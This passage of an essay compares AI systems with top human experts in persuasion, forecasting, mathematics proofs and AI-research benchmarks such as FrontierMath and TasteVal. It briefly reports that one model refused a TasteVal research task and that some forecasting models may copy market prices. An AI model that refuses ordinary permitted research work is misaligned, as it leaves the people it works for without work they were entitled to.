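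The AI beat the debaters because it could write far more in the same conversation. Whether that makes it a better persuader depends on the conditions attached to the claim. Speed is one of the requirements in Greenblatt's definition, and a campaign that wants votes won't care how it gets them. But the result doesn't suggest that the AI knew something about persuasion that the debaters didn't.

The rule for superintelligence doesn't give a clear result here either, because the threshold depends on which group represents the median professional. The best person is at 9.9 points. If the canvassers are the median, at about 7, the AI needs about 16 and falls short. If the debaters are the median, at about 8, it needs about 14, which is almost exactly where it is.

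The AI's lead extended to behaviour. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. But little of this lasted. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen to 1.9 points and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. All the conversations were in text and between strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion by someone the listener already knows and trusts.

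### Forecasting

Forecasting contests rank people over many questions, so they are a natural place to find top performers. People with exceptionally good records in these contests are called "superforecasters". Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

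The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, when the difference between the two sides was far from statistically significant. As teams, they are now about equal on these questions.

The spring and summer results don't support the claim about the best individual equally. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In the summer, four did, as Wilson reports, taking the top four places on the individual leaderboard. There were 274 bots and only ten Pros, so a bot was far more likely to finish high by luck, which makes the Pros' lead a little more impressive.

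Still, luck plays a large part in these rankings, as Metaculus warns. In the spring the best Pro averaged 25.3 points per question, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 19 to 32. The best bot averaged 20.5, with an interval from about 14 to 27. If we treat the two intervals as independent, confirming a gap of that size would take about 330 questions, and the contest had 99. So although no bot beat every Pro, the results don't show that the best Pro is a better forecaster than the best bot.

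In an open contest, by contrast, an AI system did better in total than every person who entered. It won the seasonal Metaculus Cup on 5 September 2026, the first AI system to do so. Other AI systems came second and fifth and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, and its top places change a lot from season to season. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found that only two of the spring's ten best human entrants were in the top ten partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

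A percentile rank also depends on which entrants are counted. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3 per cent. But *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that it also placed 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so more than half of that group beat it. Most of the other thousand or so people had skipped too many questions to compete.

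Claims about "superforecaster-level" AI often use the pooled forecast of a group of experts as the standard, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. This can be harder to beat than the best individual expert. Forecasts are often scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose three experts forecast three events, all of which occur. For each event, one expert says 50 per cent, another says 70 and the third says 90, and they rotate so that each expert gives each forecast once. Every expert's average score is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.117. The median forecast is 70 per cent every time, so it scores 0.09, which is better than any of the three experts.

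In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast on its benchmark. If pooling helped as much as in the example, a system that matched the median would beat every individual in the group. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute had to adjust statistically for the different questions. The institute describes the results as parity rather than a win for the AI systems.

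Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that even parity is too generous. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers often. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy prediction markets, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome, but both complaints are reasonable. The point about teamwork matters less for the claim about individuals, where the right comparison is a person working alone who has enough time and can update her forecasts.

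*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, concludes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, but reports that experts still expect top superforecasters to do better on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. The first conclusion seems right for teams and for the Cup, but four Pros finished above every bot in the summer results that Wilson published in December.

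The gap may never become very large. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that most of the remaining error comes from chance and that good forecasters are already close to the limit. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, which a £1 donation barely tests. If they are right about forecasting, an AI system might beat every person by a small margin, but its lead could never be large enough to make it superintelligent at the task. The bots have improved quickly so far, and the next year or two of contests should show whether they level off.

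### From domain expert to top performer

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to estimate how far the best people are above ordinary experts in general by placing people and AI models on one scale, using their scores on technical and scientific benchmarks. It put the average person at 0.55, a skilled generalist at 1.54, a domain expert at 2.54, a committee of domain experts at 2.97 and a top performer at 4.53. The step from domain expert to top performer is therefore about twice the step from generalist to expert.

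GPT‑5 was the strongest model on the scale. It scored 2.81, about 14 per cent of the way from domain expert to top performer. The lab expected models to reach top-performer level by October 2027, with an interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

GPT‑5 came out in August 2025 and is no longer close to the best model available. A straight line from its position to the lab's forecast would put the leading models at about 3.9 in December 2026, above the committee but still below the top performer. That figure is an extrapolation, but newer models' measured scores show that they have moved further beyond the domain experts. On GPQA Diamond, for example, GPT‑6 Astra scored 96 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent for PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited to answer the same questions.

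The top performer's position is much less certain than the domain expert's. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists only two scores for this level on technical benchmarks: 90 per cent by the top player at GeoBench, and 90 per cent on a set of mathematics problems by someone with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist may have lost the other 10 per cent to hard problems or to careless slips. The difference matters a great deal near the top of a test because scales of this kind typically convert scores to ability using the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On that measure, 90 per cent is 2.2 and 99 per cent is 4.6, so a few slips could greatly lower the best human's estimated position.

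### When both sides get full marks

A test can also be too easy to show who is better, which is called a ceiling effect. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and in most years at least one of the roughly 600 contestants gets all 42. An AI system that also gets 42 has only tied with them, even if it could have solved much harder problems.

Full marks are also weak evidence of ability. If a contestant solves each of six problems independently with probability p, the chance of solving all six is p^6, which is 53 per cent for p = 0.9 and 99 per cent for p = 0.999. The second contestant fails a hundredth as often on each problem, but both are more likely than not to get full marks. A much weaker contestant can also get full marks by luck. If 50 contestants each had a 70 per cent chance on every problem, about six of them would solve all six, and each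 of those would have only a 12 per cent chance of doing it again.

Harder problems help for a while, provided someone can write them and check the answers. In chess, having engines play each other is a more lasting solution, because the results show which is stronger without any human judgement. Manheim notes in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that asking grandmasters to grade a program's moves would have worked well in 1970 but not by the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won.

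Most professional work has no clear result, like winning a game, against which to score an AI. If human experts write the answer key, their mistakes limit what the test can measure. Suppose radiologists label 1,000 scans and get 50 of them wrong. A model that reads every scan correctly scores 95 per cent, while one that gives the same answers as the radiologists scores 100 per cent. Manheim gives the example of an AI that finds cancer on a scan where no person can see it, which the test would count as an error. The hospital could find out who was right by checking whether the patient had a visible tumour a year later, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would.

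## Producing what no expert has produced

A system extends the frontier of a field when it produces a correct result that the field's members had not already produced, such as a proof of an open conjecture. This test compares the result with the field's record, not with anyone else's score. Let K(t) be everything the field has produced and accepted by date t. A correct result extends the frontier at t if it is not in K(t) and does not follow from K(t) by routine steps. Without the second condition, multiplying two long numbers that nobody had multiplied before would extend the frontier of arithmetic.

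Neither S(a) nor S_best appears in this definition, so a system can beat every expert without extending the frontier. If the best expert scores 95 per cent on an examination and a system scores 100, the system has added nothing to the field, because the examiners already had the answers. Solving a test question that a group of experts all failed doesn't count either, if the person who wrote it knew the answer. Ordinary researchers, however, extend the frontier every week by publishing new results. A doctoral student who proves a new lemma has extended the frontier of mathematics, even if most of her department would beat her in an examination.

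An AI system may also produce something that no expert has produced but that an expert could have. Manheim expects superhuman ability in mathematics to become visible when AI systems can rigorously prove things that people cannot. But a proof of an open problem shows only that nobody had managed it yet, perhaps because few people had tried.

Evaluating a reported discovery by an AI system means asking whether the result is correct, new and important, and whether people would soon have found it anyway. The answers can differ, since a correct result may be decades old, and an important one may have come only weeks before somebody else would have published it.

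### Is it correct?

Most of the best-documented cases come from mathematics, where software can check a proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time. An unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Proving any one of the four statements in the official problem would settle it, and this proof establishes two.

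OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. If the Lean version passes, the theorem is almost certainly true, provided someone has confirmed that the statement in Lean matches the intended problem.

A Lean proof that passes doesn't show that the written proof is right, though. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof, which wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. That product is −1 at x = 0. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so its Lean proof passed even though the written proof was wrong.

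Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one point the written proof bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5 and therefore proves less. Elsewhere the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the theorem is very likely true, but the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

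OpenAI's next large release was harder to check. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4 per cent of the total, but mathematicians had had only one day to read the release, so that figure is a poor guide to how many contain errors. A company representative said that about half of the results came out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

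By contrast, several groups have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November after working with an internal version of the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisation that develops Lean and another that uses it to formalise mathematics certified both the statement and the proof the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own checks of all 175,187 files, including one with a second, independently written proof checker, which found no errors. The theorem is almost certainly true, although nobody yet fully understands the proof.

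Alpöge released a second result the same day, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They claim that a fluid can reach infinite speed even without an outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. Two days later, nobody outside the team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released.

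### Is it new?

Nobody can be sure that a result is new, because nobody knows the whole literature. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT‑5 had solved ten of the open ones, but *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that it had found the solutions in ten existing papers. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. The answers were correct and finding them was useful, but GPT‑5 had not produced a new result.

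The question is less clear-cut when a theorem is new but some of the ideas behind it are not. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems that OpenAI said had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. The theorems are still new, but the use of these ideas means that people had been making progress and deserve some of the credit.

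### Is it important?

Proof checkers can't measure a result's importance, so people in the field have to judge it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in his own area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae.

Such judgements are more reliable when experts make them before anyone knows which problems AI systems will solve. Otherwise, people may be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever got solved was important. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this by using a fixed list of 68 problems, which Bloom chose from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he required at minimum that a person who solved one could publish the solution in a high-level journal.

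A model must write a complete Lean proof or disproof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can use only software tools and a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, with no internet access.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the first results in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* in September 2026. GPT‑6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

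| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These prices leave out the failed attempts. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved problem. Astra failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. If each of those attempts had the same chance of success, 172 failures would rule out a chance above about 1.7 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried, but at these budgets it could hardly ever solve most of the others.

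The score may understate how good the models are at finding proofs, because they also have to write the proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, about unit distances, its ordinary written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25 per cent, many of them through OpenAI's October release. The best model in Epoch's first run had solved 3 per cent on one attempt with $300. The 25 per cent covers everyone's attempts at any cost, so it is a better measure of how fast the frontier is moving than of what a given model can do.

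A fixed list also makes the failures public. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, pointed out that in August OpenAI did not say how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve. For the October release, OpenAI published the number of tasks it had attempted and estimates of the computing used.

### Would people soon have found it anyway?

A problem's age is a weak guide to how long people would have needed to solve it, because it doesn't show how hard they had tried. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that this made early AI solutions to Erdős problems difficult to interpret, because many of those problems had attracted little attention and turned out to be easy.

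People had tried to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years, and had recently got much closer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the main idea to the 2021 doctoral thesis of Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed it further with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They build a solution from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is well behaved on its own, but in the combined solution the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The outside force in their solution was too irregular to meet the conditions of the prize, so the remaining task was to make the layers add up to a smooth force.

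Two teams using AI then took that step within hours of each other. The evening before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a solution for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Without OpenAI, the two or someone else using AI would probably have solved the full problem soon.

How long people would have taken without AI is much less certain. Buckmaster wrote that progress had been slow for most of the past year, even with help from AI systems. So the fourth question has no definite answer until someone specifies which tools the people may use. In defining top-expert-dominating AI, Greenblatt deals with a similar difficulty by restricting the experts to the AI tools of January 2023.

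Part of another Millennium Prize Problem may have gone unsolved for lack of labour. Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the prize problem requires showing, first, that the theory stands on firm mathematical footing and, second, that it predicts no massless particles. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. A committee of five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released by then.

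The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, except that it was very complicated. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, an AI system could extend what is known in many areas by doing long and difficult work that too few people were available to do, without needing any idea that the best experts couldn't have had. Witten sees no comparable groundwork for the second part of the problem, and guesses a solution is still far off.

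### Search, direction and credit

Someone can accept that a result is correct, new and important, and still deny that the AI system deserves much credit for it, perhaps because it took so much search. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. They worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, and one of the company's researchers put the cost at several million dollars. If all 10,000 ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. A human institute that put that much work into one problem might solve it too.

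The amount of search involved is a good reason not to conclude that the model is a better mathematician than the best person. When a large institute solves a problem, that doesn't show that anyone on its staff is the best in the world. But the theorem still advances mathematics, because it is just as true and new however much search it took.

A large amount of search is also not enough by itself. A proof checker can reject any number of bad proofs, but something still has to produce a good one, and 172 attempts at the harder Erdős problems produced none.

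The cost may also fall quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $4 million today would cost about $1,000 in six years, which would largely answer the complaint about expense.

A more serious complaint is that humans directed the work. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions of them to different groups of agents. When the agents unexpectedly solved a version of the Euler problem, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also passed the most useful ideas between groups, including to the group that succeeded. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

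There is also a dispute about data. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for his own work on the problem, and he asked the company whether it had trained its model on those sessions. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that he got no answer about training. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company considers it unlikely, but possible, that anonymised records of how the pair used its products improved its models.

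Students get credit for what they prove even when their supervisors choose the problems and suggest approaches, and it seems fair to treat an AI system the same way. But this doesn't show how much the human direction mattered. The best way to find out is to remove it, as Epoch did in its Erdős run. Each model had to work without human help once it had the problem, and Astra still solved two problems. This shows that an AI system can extend the frontier of mathematics without human guidance, although Bloom chose the problems.

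Nobody seems to have run the same test on the Navier–Stokes proof. If neither the agents nor the staff would have succeeded without the other, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the proof belongs to each. The evidence supports the claim that people and an AI system together extended what was known, but not that the AI system would have done so alone.

The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Clay Mathematics Institute now has to decide whether such a proof qualifies for its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predate AI, and the institute had not decided by early December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of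 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### New results and new ideas

An AI system can produce a new result without giving people a new idea they can use. In March 2016, for example, AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human player would choose the move at about 1 in 10,000. The move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

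Move 37 was a new result, a good move that almost no expert would have played. But a move comes without an explanation, so it gives players a new idea only if they can work out why it was good and apply the same reasoning in other positions.

Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn such ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess and other games. They searched the program's internal calculations for patterns that influenced its moves, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Then they turned these patterns into puzzles for four top grandmasters. The players first chose moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. Four players are too few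 to measure the size of the effect, and some of the gain may have come from practice. But the study suggests that people can learn at least some of the ideas that AlphaZero had found and they had not.

The unit-distance proof gave mathematicians a new idea by using methods from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques helped solve other important problems within days, and that people substantially improved on the original result within weeks.

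The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not reached that stage. Alpöge warned that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Rubinstein has been writing an explanation in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Mathematicians can use the theorem in the meantime. Many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that assumption is now justified whether or not anyone understands the proof.

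## Winning in total and winning on every item

An AI system can score higher than every expert on a test and still fail items that some of them solved. In the table below, three experts and an AI system take a test of ten items, each worth one point if solved and zero otherwise.

| Item | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Best of the three | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
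| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 40% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The mean and median expert scores are both 40 per cent, and the best expert, Expert 1, scores 50 per cent. The AI system scores 60 per cent, more than the average or the best expert. But the combined human score, which counts an item as solved if any expert solved it, is 80 per cent. The system fails items 5, 7 and 8, each of which at least one expert solved, and solves item 9, which no expert solved.

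The system doesn't have per-item superiority over any of the three experts. It scores twice as high as Expert 3 but fails item 8, which Expert 3 solves. This matters to an employer deciding whether to keep the experts, because together with the system they could solve nine items, three more than the system alone, if someone can tell which answer to trust.

### The order of the claims

Let M(i) be the best score that anyone in the group achieves on item i, and let S_comb, the combined human score, be the average of M(i) over all items. No person h can score above M(i) on item i, because M(i) is the highest of a set of scores that includes hers. Averaging over the items gives S(h) ≤ S_comb for everyone, including the best individual expert. Therefore:

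S_mean ≤ S_best ≤ S_comb

In the table these are 40, 50 and 80 per cent. The last two would be equal only if one person had the best result on every item.

Per-item superiority over the whole group means that s(a, i) ≥ M(i) for every item. Averaging over items gives S(a) ≥ S_comb, so the system's score is at least the combined score, and therefore at least the best individual's score and the mean. If the system is strictly better on even one item, its score exceeds all three.

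None of the claims about totals implies that an AI system does better on every item. Suppose a second AI system solves items 2 to 10 but fails item 1, the only item that all three experts solved. It still scores 90 per cent, which is higher than even the combined human score.

On pass/fail items, a system can't exceed the experts' combined score without solving items that no expert solved. It has to solve more of these than it fails among the items that the experts did solve. The first AI system fails three items that some expert solved, so it would need to solve at least four that no expert solved, and the test has only two.

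Graded marks make it easier to exceed the combined score. A system must still beat the best human mark on at least one item, but that could mean getting 86 instead of 85 on an essay that everyone could write.

The combined score also depends on how many people are in the group. Suppose a fourth expert joins and solves only item 10. The mean falls from 40 to 32.5 per cent, the best individual score stays at 50, and the combined score rises to 90. The AI system is now further ahead of the average expert and further behind the combined score, although its own score has not changed.

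### Luck in the best of several attempts

Part of any combined score is luck. Suppose eight equally good experts each have an independent 30 per cent chance of solving any given item. Each scores about 30 per cent, but together they solve about 94 per cent of the items (1 − 0.7^8). A single expert who took the test eight times and counted every item she had solved at least once would also score about 94 per cent. The extra 64 points come from repeated attempts, not from differences in what the experts know. An AI system with a 60 per cent chance on each item would score far below the combined score, even though it is twice as likely as any one of the experts to solve a given item.

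Taking the best of several attempts raises an AI system's score in the same way, whether the work is graded or marked pass/fail. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two attempts averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of eight 1.42.

A combined score can be meaningful even when luck contributes to it. If a proof checker can identify correct proofs, eight mathematicians working separately can deliver any correct proof that one of them finds. But if a hospital can't tell which of eight doctors' diagnoses is right, the combined score overstates what the doctors can do together.

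### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition that measured an AI system against both the average and the combined human score. The problems came from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, which ranges from upper-undergraduate problems to ones that challenge Fields Medalists. About 40 people took part at MIT, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and specialists with advanced training. They formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

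The AI system was OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting, one of the two best models on the benchmark at the time. The problem counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| Best team | 26% | 6 |
| All teams combined | 35% | 8 |

The model beat the average team by less than one problem, which Epoch AI treats as roughly a tie, but it scored below the best team. The model solved five problems, and the teams together solved those five and three more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five as the model.

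It is unclear which human score is the right one. The average understates what a fully qualified team would do, because the problems covered four specialised areas and no team had an expert in all of them. The combined score corrects for this but also gives people eight tries at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI concludes that the fair figure for these problems is between the two, at around 20 to 30 per cent.

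The teams' results suggest that luck played a smaller part than it could have. If each team had an independent 19 per cent chance of solving each problem, the eight together would have solved about 81 per cent of them. They solved only 35 per cent, so the teams must have solved many of the same problems. Most of the problems that no team solved were probably too hard for any of them in the time available.

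Time seriously limited the human teams. With 23 problems in 270 minutes, a team that worked on one problem at a time would have had less than 12 minutes for each. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and people might have gained much more from a longer contest than the model would have.

The problems also favoured the people, because Epoch wanted to compare reasoning instead of knowledge and picked ones that needed little background or suited the participants' training. Epoch thought AI systems were very likely already ahead on the full benchmark, which covers more areas than any one mathematician knows well. It also estimated human scores on that benchmark by adjusting for difficulty, and got 30 per cent for the average team and 52 per cent for all teams combined. But the adjustment did not work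 well, as it predicted 37 per cent for o4-mini, which had actually scored 19 per cent.

These results show that the choice of human score can determine whether the model or the humans win, even when both answer the same questions. The model is long out of date, so the results aren't evidence of how current systems compare with mathematicians.

### TasteVal

A newer test uses something close to the combined human score as its standard. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and AI models design experiments in AI research and interpret the results, which is part of what researchers call "taste". It has eight tasks, such as training a small language model or choosing the data for one. Participants describe experiments in words, and a separate AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, codes and runs them so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt may use 40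 hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip, and up to 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Each expert attempted one task once, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and at least two experts attempted each task. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

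The main measure compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same score. If the best expert uses all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. A second measure rates the final result on a linear scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's scores 1.

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result (95% interval) |
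|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Best human attempt per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |

Opus 5.5 beat the standard on both speed and quality, but by much more on speed. The gap may widen, because the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final results have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

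The experts were helped here because only the best attempt at each task counted, out of three on average, while each model's score is an average over six runs. So Opus 5.5 had to beat a higher score than the average expert's. A company could also pick the best of several attempts by the model. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, so the company could run the model 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the run that did best on the validation data, a set of examples for checking progress.

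Still, the best of about three people is not the best in the field. The result also doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 beats the best of the 24. The ordering S_best ≤ S_comb assumes that everyone tries every item, but nobody attempted more than one task, so an expert who was the best of the 24 at all eight could have shown it on only one.

These totals also don't show that the model wins on every task. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its figures cover seven. Jaffe and Sherburn show separate progress curves for four tasks, and on those its typical run beat the best human attempt at lower cost. But they also report that compute multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The overall figure is a geometric mean, and multipliers of 4.2 on five tasks and 0.5 on two would also give about 2.3. In that case, the model would need twice as much computing as the expert on those two tasks.

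Fable 5.1 scored slightly above the best human attempts overall, but the experts were better at parts of the job. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results vary by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned a poor idea halfway through.

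Clear feedback helped the models too. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and no expert tried the tasks with the scoring hidden, so experts' results might have fallen just as much. Real AI research often lacks such a clear measure of progress, so the models' lead there could be smaller than in the test.

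### Efficiency

Per-item superiority only covers the items on a test. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a stricter standard that applies to everything a system might do in a field. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page from an online reference work that he helped found, an agent is efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. This has two parts:

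- Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. You can't predict whether the agent's estimate will be too high or too low. If e is its estimate of a quantity X, then the expected value of X − e, given everything you know, is zero.
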